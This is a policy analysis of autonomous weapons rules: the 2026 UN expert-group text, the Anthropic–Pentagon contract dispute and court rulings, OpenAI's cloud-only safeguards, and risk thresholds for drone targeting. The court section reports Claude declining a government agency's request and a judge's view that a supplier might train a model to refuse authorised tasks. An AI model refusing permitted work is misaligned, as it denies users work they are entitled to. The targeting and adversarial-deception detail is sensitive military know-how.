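The experts kept more of the December draft's definition than of its rules. Three sources describe most of the changes: Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of statements governments made a week after the adoption.

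| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | No use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires | Prohibition dropped; people must be able to understand the expected effects |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Mission settings | The system may not significantly change them without a person | Dropped |
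| Targets | Military objects only | Dropped |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain if the weapon can't comply with the law | Dropped |
| Modified weapons | New review after significant changes | Dropped |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Dropped |
| Responsibility | Machines can't take it over from people | Kept |

The prohibition on unpredictable effects was probably the most important loss. Because it applied to "the circumstances of their use", it would have made the legality of an attack depend on the place and time as well as the weapon. Brazil and the ICRC both told the United Nations meeting that the prohibition was missing from the final text.

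Dropping it doesn't make such attacks lawful. The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the protocol requires. The protocol doesn't mention anticipating those effects, although it is hard to limit effects one can't foresee. The December wording would have made this link explicit and applied it to autonomous weapons, including for states that haven't joined the protocol, such as the United States and Türkiye. The remaining requirement, in the chair's summary, is that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This is weaker, because a commander may understand that a weapon's effects are uncertain and launch it anyway.

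The drafts of summer 2026 went further than December's on this point. By July, one paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Some delegations objected that these weren't agreed legal terms, and on 3 September the chair tried to save the paragraph by explaining what each term meant in this context. The adopted text contains none of the four. Brazil later complained that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version, but none of those words appears in the December draft. That draft did require the people responsible to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

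Some of the deletions have a more ordinary explanation. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair said he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because neither "shall" nor "should" worked. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the matter for future negotiations.

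The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" matters because "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Greece preferred the old wording but told the United Nations meeting that it could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Losing "context-appropriate" matters less, since states can hardly apply any such standard without considering the context. Italy described the control as direct or indirect, and Türkiye said for the record that it didn't read the text as requiring constant direct control over a weapon. On those readings, an officer who sets a munition's limits before launch could satisfy the requirement.

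The December draft was fairly specific about the limits to be set. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself, keep it within a defined perimeter, and make sure that someone could deactivate it in time or that it would disable itself. Accounts of what remains in the report differ in emphasis. Brazil spoke of a "baseline of measures", Norway said the report lists only some of the relevant measures, and the ICRC found that it restates general legal principles but lacks the operational guidance that developers and users need.

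The deleted rule on mission settings is an example of such guidance. A commander who limits a search to 10 square kilometres has little control if the software can expand it to 50. Norway and France named this subject among those left out of the report. Türkiye had stated on record that it could accept such a rule if the weapon could still navigate and protect itself autonomously within settings that a person had authorised. This seems a reasonable compromise, and it suggests that states could agree on a rule with more time.

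Human Rights Watch says the final version narrows the text from international law in general to humanitarian law alone. The chair's summary mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be broader than humanitarian law, since human rights law also applies in wartime to some extent. How much the difference matters depends on how governments interpret the phrase.

### What the parties want

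The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions that go beyond the September elements, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons wouldn't risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

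The ICRC would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. The rule would also prevent some militarily valuable attacks. Armies often move ammunition in ordinary lorries, and a commander could no longer send an autonomous drone to find and strike them on a road, even on a night when she was sure that only the enemy was using it. She could still have an operator pick out each lorry.

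Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, has similar aims. Anews reports that it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva in March, argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is more convincing about fair blame than about what courts can do. A law could hold a commander responsible for whatever her weapon hits, even if she couldn't have foreseen it, but punishing someone who had no way of understanding the weapon would be scapegoating, which the tracing condition is meant to avoid.

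The United States accepts that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law of armed conflict, and praised the September paragraphs on both, but it doesn't think a new treaty is needed. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the US sought flexibility in the wording on human judgment and, like Russia, favours national guidelines over binding international rules. US diplomats wanted several more years of work, with specialist subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what each country does. They named the review of modified weapons as one subject on which the group had run out of time.

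Russia also calls human control important, but it would leave the form and method to each state. It sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. That may be true of some weapons, since a more accurate munition can spare people whom a bomb would kill, but it is a reason to write restrictions carefully rather than to have none. If each state decides for itself what control means, other states also have no standard by which to object to what it does.

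By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch reports that 70 of them are among the convention's 128 parties. Brazil had spoken for a group of 47 states and Algeria for the African parties. Austria argued that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in their final week. Many of these governments thought the September text was too weak but wanted to negotiate from it, and Ireland called it an "agreed minimal basis".

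Singapore raised the most practical objection to moving quickly, arguing that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty could reply that those states have little reason to compromise while talks without a deadline remain an option.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva for five days in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

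Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference reached a compromise that gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The conference's president expected the work to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it should only regulate.

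The choice of verb has some practical importance, because a mandate to negotiate would have committed the parties to bargaining over a text they expected to adopt. Under this one, a government can take part for two years, agree to much of the content, and then insist that the result be voluntary guidelines. Still, the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument, whereas this one is for the instrument itself.

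Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that armies were already using the technology.

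The ICRC also urged states to act on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In October, 163 states had backed the resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. That vote doesn't mean that all 163 governments would accept any particular prohibition, but it raises the possibility of a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could block the text. Governments took that route with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention includes both the main military powers and the states that want to restrain them. If the talks stay within the convention, any instrument the experts produce by 2028 will again need the agreement of every party.

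## The Anthropic dispute: "fully autonomous weapons" as a contract term

A supplier can limit the use of autonomous weapons by contract with only the buyer's consent, rather than the consent of the many governments needed for a treaty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. Until 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

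### From the January memorandum to the break

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract to buy AI services.

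Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Michael's office is among those that must approve an autonomous weapon before development. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He still gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

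Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, yet the following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

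### What Anthropic excluded, and why

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". This is the functional sense of full autonomy, in which nobody has to act between activation and strike.

Amodei argued that frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, are "simply not reliable enough" today to power fully autonomous weapons. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He did not object to such weapons in principle and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital".

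A limit based on reliability should end when the models become reliable. Amodei gave no error rate or test that would show this, and he didn't say who would judge the result. He also wanted "proper guardrails", and argued that without oversight these weapons can't be relied on for the judgement that professional troops show "every day". Troops don't always show that judgement, as the crew that attacked the Kunduz hospital demonstrated, so the comparison needs error rates for both. Better models might not remove all of Anthropic's concerns, which are partly about what governments would do with weapons that work well. In a January essay that the court quotes, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

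One of the main problems with the functional definition as law is that it would also ban defensive guns like Phalanx. It avoids this problem as a contract term because Anthropic's term restricts only what the Pentagon does with Claude, and these guns don't need a language model to recognise a fast missile.

The wording is still open to dispute, partly because there are two versions of it. A fully autonomous munition that wrecks an unattended radar is perhaps not "lethal", while "autonomous warfare" might include software that runs a battle without being part of any weapon. Amodei and Michael probably had much the same thing in mind in February, but people who took no part in their discussions must also be able to apply the contract.

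### The Pentagon's case for any lawful use

The Pentagon argues mainly that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how its forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. A company's executives don't answer to voters for a lost battle, and contract drafters can't foresee every emergency in which a commander might need the software.

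Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, an officer whose base is under attack by a drone swarm might have to phone a supplier before using a defence that depends on Claude. The Patriot batteries that needed Air Force permission to fire in 2003 had a similar problem, but that permission came from the same chain of command.

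Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military. This is a good answer for clear cases, because a supplier that declines in advance to sell a product for a particular purpose isn't commanding anyone. It is less complete for borderline cases, where someone has to decide whether a particular use is excluded. If the supplier decides, it has some influence over the operation.

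Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department didn't want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's clause would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The disagreement was mainly about who could change the limit later. US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the department can waive or rewrite its own directive, so "any lawful use" leaves most of that choice to the department. There is a democratic case for this arrangement, but it would be stronger if the Pentagon published the results of its weapon reviews.

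The two sides also give different accounts of which uses Anthropic excludes. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic maintains that it had given up every restriction except the two. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms, or he may read "autonomous warfare" broadly enough to include battle-management software.

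The department could buy from other suppliers. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) notes that the department also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that Anthropic was the only one of the four not supplying the new internal network. If one supplier refuses a use that others accept, its refusal may determine whose software goes into a weapon without preventing the weapon from being built.

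### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. The August win and September loss reported in the press were in separate cases.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dealt with a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found no evidence that Anthropic would or could sabotage Claude. The record did not support the Pentagon's fear of a "backdoor", because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model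 once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and she did not rule that it had to accept Anthropic's clause. But she found that the measures that went beyond ending a contract, including the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, were unlawful.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation in April, and on 25 September it upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. It ruled under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority therefore distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic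 might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't perform authorised tasks, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic could do this during training, before the Pentagon receives a model, so its lack of access afterwards didn't settle the matter.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude declined to help researchers at a government agency, and in the other, Anthropic said an operation the Pentagon was considering would breach its terms. Lin had found similar evidence weak. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation,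 but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company didn't object.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, whereas Lin considered the exclusion retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the 2018 law required malicious intent, as the older one does.

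Both rulings remained in force in late November. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under § 3252 and the related actions of other agencies, while the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full D.C. Circuit, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

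Neither ruling depended on which weapons count as fully autonomous. But the September ruling affects any company that wants a contract clause limiting their use. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, openly insisting on a limit and training a model to respect it might be enough to make the supplier a risk. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That may be an exaggeration, since the majority also relied on specific incidents, but a cautious supplier would still have a reason not to ask for limits.

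### OpenAI's wording and the cloud-only safeguard

OpenAI (2026) announced three red lines for its work with the Pentagon, including a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". It claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The contract's restrictions are narrower than the red line. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but the Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", as quoted in Briefly's *OpenA says Pentagon set 'scary precedent' binning Anthropic*. The Pentagon also may not use the system to make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

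One objection to this clause is that it forbids only what other rules already forbid. It may cover even less than it seems to, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "control", a word US diplomats have long resisted. However, a weapon approved only for semi-autonomous use needs an operator to select its targets, which is effectively human control. For such a weapon, the clause would give OpenAI a contractual ground for objecting if the Pentagon ignored its own policy. But if officials had approved a munition that selects its own targets, the clause probably wouldn't stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

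The clause's effect also depends on which version of the policy applies. If the clause refers to the policy in force at any given time, the Pentagon could weaken the limit by rewriting the directive, which Trump has ordered it to update. If it refers to the policy at the time of signing, the 2023 rules would continue to apply to OpenAI's models even after an update.

OpenAI relies on more than the clause. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment, in which OpenAI's models run in data centres rather than on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety software there, including classifiers that check how people use the models, and security-cleared OpenAI staff are involved. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limit and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

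Keeping the model off the drone prevents some uses. A munition that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre. Even with a good link, if a reply takes 3 seconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 83 metres before it arrives. That delay is too long for steering the last part of a dive at a moving truck.

A 3-second delay, however, hardly matters for choosing which truck a drone ten minutes away should attack. A model in a data centre could make that choice for a group of simple armed drones, and the combined system would select and engage targets even though the drones carried no AI model. Cloud-only deployment therefore limits where the model runs more than which decisions it can make.

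OpenAI's classifiers might catch such an arrangement, but they would need data on how the model's answers are used. A request to mark every military truck in 50 aerial images could come from an analyst writing a report or from a program that sends an armed drone to each truck. OpenAI would have to inspect the connected software to tell the difference.

In a leaked message to staff, Amodei, whose competing company had just been displaced, called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. The criticism applies more to the contract clause than to the deployment, which does make some weapons impractical.

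It is somewhat odd that the Pentagon accepted this agreement after accusing Anthropic of wanting a veto. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, which could in principle block a request during an operation. Anthropic couldn't do that with a model it had already handed over. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or cared mostly about the written standard, which in OpenAI's case depends on the Pentagon's own rules.

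### Recommending, coordinating and guiding

The wordings are easiest to compare on three tasks a military might give such a model: recommending targets, coordinating a group of drones on a mission set by a person, and guiding a weapon after launch. The last two each split into two cases, depending on whether a person has picked the specific objects to attack.

| Use of the model | Anthropic's exclusion | OpenAI's contract clause | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? |
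|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends targets, and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| Coordinates drones against tanks that a commander picked | Allowed | Allowed | No, while the links hold |
| Coordinates drones that search an area for any tank, while she watches | Disputed | Disputed | No, while the links hold |
| Guides a munition to a truck that an operator marked | Allowed | Allowed | Yes, if the model must be on board |
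| Guides a munition that finds its own target, with nobody supervising | Prohibited | Disputed | Yes, if the model must be on board |

Only the last use is clearly within Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's clause doesn't clearly prohibit any of the five, because whether it applies in the hard cases depends on what the Pentagon's policy requires for that weapon. OpenAI's published red line would seem to rule out both kinds of search, since the model would be directing autonomous weapons, but the contract uses the narrower wording.

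The drone group that searches an area is likely to cause the most argument. Suppose a commander orders 20 drones to destroy any tank within 5 km. The model finds the tanks, assigns a drone to each and replaces any that are shot down, while she watches a map and can call off the attack. Anthropic could argue that the model has automated both selecting and engaging, and that a person with only a veto is "on" the loop, not in it. The Pentagon could answer that she gave the order and can stop the attack, so humans are not "entirely" out of the loop. Both readings are reasonable. Under OpenAI's clause, the two sides could argue over whether the model directs the drones "independently", and then over whether policy requires human control of them.

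More precise wording could settle this case. The parties could borrow the Pentagon's idea of a selected target and agree that the model may not choose the object of an attack unless an operator has already picked that object or a specific group containing it. This clause would prohibit the search for any tank, whether or not the commander was watching. The Pentagon might reject it for that reason, but both sides would know what it ruled out.

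Such a clause would not restrict recommendations, which are probably the most natural job for a language model. Neither company's wording restricts them either. If an officer approved Claude's proposals as hurriedly as Israeli officers reportedly approved names from Lavender, a human would still be in the loop, but the reliability problem that Amodei gave as his reason would remain. To limit this use, a contract would have to specify what the officer must check and how much time and independent information she must have, and the supplier would need some way to verify that she made the checks.

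## Operationally relevant autonomy as a threshold for deployment

"Operationally relevant autonomy" is a proposed term for as much freedom to select and engage targets as a stated mission requires, within limits that a commander can set and testers can check. Officials who agree that a weapon is fully autonomous can still disagree about whether to use it, usually because they disagree about how much freedom it would have on a particular mission and whether the mission requires that much. This working definition has no legal force, so a weapon that met the proposed threshold would still have to satisfy the US standard of human judgment, or whatever other rules applied to it.

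A weapon can miss this threshold by having too little or too much autonomy for its mission. A drone that needs a radio link has too little for a valley where the enemy jams every frequency. A drone that searches for six hours when the target can be there for only one has too much, because the extra five hours add chances to hit something else and none to hit the target. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence made the test of autonomy whether a machine understands a commander's intent as a person would, but that ability matters here only if the mission requires it.

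### Four published tests

The simplest test is in *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019). Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, thought "meaningful human control" was useless without further definition and proposed that reviewers assess three factors. Time is the longest period that could pass between people losing the ability to abort or divert the weapon and its last possible strike. Geography is the size and contents of the area where it might strike. Discernment is how well the weapon distinguishes its targets from everything else, and how strictly it must do so before it attacks.

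Reviewers would judge the three factors together, so a weapon that did badly on one would have to do well on the others. The AMRAAM, a US air-to-air missile, passes easily. It flies for a few minutes, within roughly 100 km of the aircraft that fired it, towards a target the pilot designated. An anti-personnel mine can stay dangerous for decades and can't distinguish a soldier from a child or an animal. Cook would therefore allow such mines only in places without civilians, and only if the army removed them when the war ended or civilians began to come in. A planned unmanned vessel falls between these two. It could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact, and Cook suggests making it check in regularly, patrol a smaller area or look for a narrower range of targets.

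Cook's factors closely resemble the terms in the earlier estimate of a munition's false matches, *r* × *A* × *T*. If only the expected number of mistakes mattered, halving the time would make up for doubling the area. But a test that lets one factor offset another could approve a weapon with poor discernment for a crowded market because it would be active for only a few seconds. Cook concedes that the weighing could lead to endless debate and that states would probably exploit the grey area. He replies that lawyers already weigh equally vague factors when they apply the proportionality rule. That is a fair answer for close cases, and a minimum standard for each factor would rule out the worst ones.

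*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, proposes three kinds of control. The first applies to the weapon and includes limits on its targets, task, duration, area and effects, and a means of switching it off. The second applies to human supervision. The third applies to the surroundings, which Cook treats mostly as a given. An army can use the weapon in a place without civilians, or keep civilians out while it is active, for example by closing a road for an hour.

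The other two tests focus more on the people who use the weapon. Work wrote seven principles for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. Under these principles, a chain of command must set the objectives and limits, and anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must have enough information about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. After that, the weapon may complete the attack by itself. Work considers the US standard of human judgment met if the strike follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

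Work opposes a general rule that people must supervise every step. One US bomb releases 40 small munitions, called skeets, and each finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. Work warns that such a rule could lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons instead.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a study for the US Army War College, builds on Work's principles and groups the rules under certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. The military would certify operators through a course with simulated missions, as the US Army does for soldiers who call in artillery and air strikes. The rank needed to release a weapon would depend on the weapon. A division or a joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion might control less controversial ones. Staff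 would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, time without human contact and permitted targets. After an unintended attack, investigators with technical expertise would look for the cause, and the Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it has for aviation.

Deveraux also argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design every weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it. By that reasoning a landmine has a human in the loop, so the phrase can't help anyone decide which weapons to approve. The checklist is much more useful for that decision, because a weapon can fail it.

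The tests differ on how early human judgment may come. Deveraux holds that planning by a trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement. Boulanin and colleagues hold that involvement at earlier stages can't replace controls at the point of use, where people can judge the specific attack. In practice these positions may be fairly close. A brigade staff that spent the previous day studying one valley for one attack has judged that specific attack, unlike an office that approved the weapon two years earlier. But the staff's knowledge also goes out of date, and Work's principles set no limit on how old it may be.

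### Six questions and one mission

Suppose an enemy battery fires rockets at a town every night and drives off within minutes. Scouts have seen its launchers enter a farming district where jamming cuts most radio links. A brigade has a group of drones that each carry several small bombs, so the group can attack repeatedly. The four tests yield six questions for whoever must approve the mission.

| Question | Where it comes from | A possible answer |
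|---|---|---|
| What does the mission need? | Deveraux | To find launchers that move after firing, where operators can't approve each strike |
| What may the drones attack? | Cook; Boulanin and colleagues | One model of launcher with its rocket tubes raised; never people, lorries or anything within 200 metres of a house |
| Where, and for how long? | All four | 100 km² of farmland for one hour |
| How did anyone show that they perform well enough? | Work | Trials at night and in rain against local lorries, farm machinery and decoys |
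| What ends the mission? | Boulanin and colleagues | The hour runs out, a drone loses track of its position, or an operator recalls the group |
| Who answers for it? | Deveraux; Work | The commander for the order, the testers for the evidence, the manufacturer for any defect it hid |

Every question needs an acceptable answer, however good the answers to the others are. This makes the threshold stricter than Cook's test, and it adds the question about need, which Cook's factors leave out. Deveraux comes closest to that question by asking units to state in their orders why conditions, such as jamming or a lack of air support, warrant an autonomous weapon.

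How much autonomy a weapon needs often depends on how recent the army's information is. A launcher that can drive at 40 km/h in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of 100 km² about 8 minutes after a scout loses sight of it, and anywhere in a circle of 2,500 km² after 42 minutes. A brigade that can launch within 8 minutes therefore needs far less autonomy than one that takes 42, and may be able to meet the threshold by buying better scouts instead of better drones.

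### What a larger area does to the risk

Suppose the drones meet 20 non-targets in the 100 km², such as grain lorries and combine harvesters. Each has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrongful attack. The chance of at least one wrongful attack among *n* non-targets, each with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 20 non-targets this is about 2%. If the brigade widens the search to 2,500 km², making each side of the area five times as long, and the density stays the same, the drones meet 500 non-targets and the chance rises to about 39%. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.5, and the chance of two or more is 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk can grow with the search area while the software and its error rate stay the same.

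The brigade would run the same 39% risk by searching the smaller area on 25 nights, if it met 20 new non-targets each night. An officer who approves one mission at a time would see a 2% risk each time, and perhaps nobody would calculate the combined risk. Whoever approves the weapon therefore needs an estimate of how often units will use it. Price used to limit how often they did. Deveraux notes that commanders were likely to hesitate before firing an expensive loitering weapon without a known target, and expects cheap drones to change that. An army that can afford to waste hundreds of drones will send them on many more searches.

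An error rate of 0.1% is also hard to prove. As with the radar-hunting munition, it takes about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A trial means an encounter with a non-target, so a long flight over empty fields does not count. If the drones make one mistake during the tests, about 4,700 trials are needed.

Even a proven error rate of 0.1% would leave the wide search very risky. Reducing its risk to the small search's 2% would require an error rate of about 0.004%, and demonstrating that rate would take some 74,000 trials without an error. Shrinking the search area is usually much easier than proving that the software is 25 times better.

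### Why the real risk may be worse

These calculations assume that each encounter is independent, that the tests resemble the mission and that nobody is trying to fool the drones, all of which are unlikely in a war.

The drones run the same software, so they tend to fail together. Suppose the software makes no mistakes in dry weather but wrongly attacks 10% of non-targets in wet snow, which falls on one day in a hundred. The average error rate is still 0.1%. On most days the wide search would cause no wrongful attacks, but on a snowy day it would cause about 50 if the drones had enough bombs.

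Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. If testers arranged 100 encounters on each of 30 randomly chosen days, they would have their 3,000 trials but would have sampled the weather only 30 times. There is a 74% chance that none of those days would be snowy, and the drones would pass without an error. The testers would need about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once. They could test in snow on purpose, but only if they suspected that snow mattered.

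Conditions also change after the tests. Farmers may buy a new harvester with a long raised chute that looks like a rocket tube, or refugees may arrive with tractors and trailers. The confidence figure applies only to the objects the drones were tested on, so a commander needs to know what those objects were as well as the percentage the testers reported.

An enemy can make the problem worse by looking for the software's mistakes. Enemy soldiers might fix drainpipes to an abandoned bus in different arrangements until they learn which shape attracts an attack, then put that shape beside a school. An error rate measured in chance encounters doesn't predict how often the software will err in encounters an enemy has arranged. Testers can imitate this by having a separate team try to deceive the drones, although a real enemy will have longer to practise and may find other tricks.

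Cook also warns of hacking, coding errors, and opposing machines reacting to each other faster than people can follow. Cook's example is the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 10% in minutes. Automated trading at least made the fall worse, but US agencies disagreed about what started it. Opposing drones might interact in ways that neither side could discover in testing, because neither would have the other's software.

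The figures of 2% and 39% are therefore better for comparing limits than for predicting outcomes. They are a good reason for a commander to prefer the smaller area, but she can't conclude from them that it is safe.

### Need does not make a weapon lawful

Even when the threshold for deployment starts from what the mission needs, that need doesn't make using a weapon lawful. Suppose the enemy brings its rockets forward in ordinary lorries, so the brigade needs drones that attack lorries. If the software can't distinguish an ammunition lorry from one full of grain, using the drones on a busy road would be unlawful, however badly the town needed protection.

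Treating operational need only as an upper limit on autonomy can answer this objection. Need can rule out autonomy that the mission doesn't require, but it can't make up for problems with a weapon's targets or performance. The lorry-hunting drones pass the test of need but fail the test of targets and performance, so the brigade may not use them.

This reply is slightly too simple, because need does affect how certain an attacker must be. Deveraux argues that a planned attack near civilians requires high certainty about the target, while soldiers about to be overrun may act on less. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, takes a similar view of the law in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), arguing that the certainty required depends on both the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. National manuals word the standard differently. Under Norway's, an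 object must be more likely than not a lawful target, while those of France and Spain use the phrase "reasonable certainty". Taken alone, the Norwegian wording would let a drone attack at 51% confidence, so it could be wrong in nearly half of such cases.

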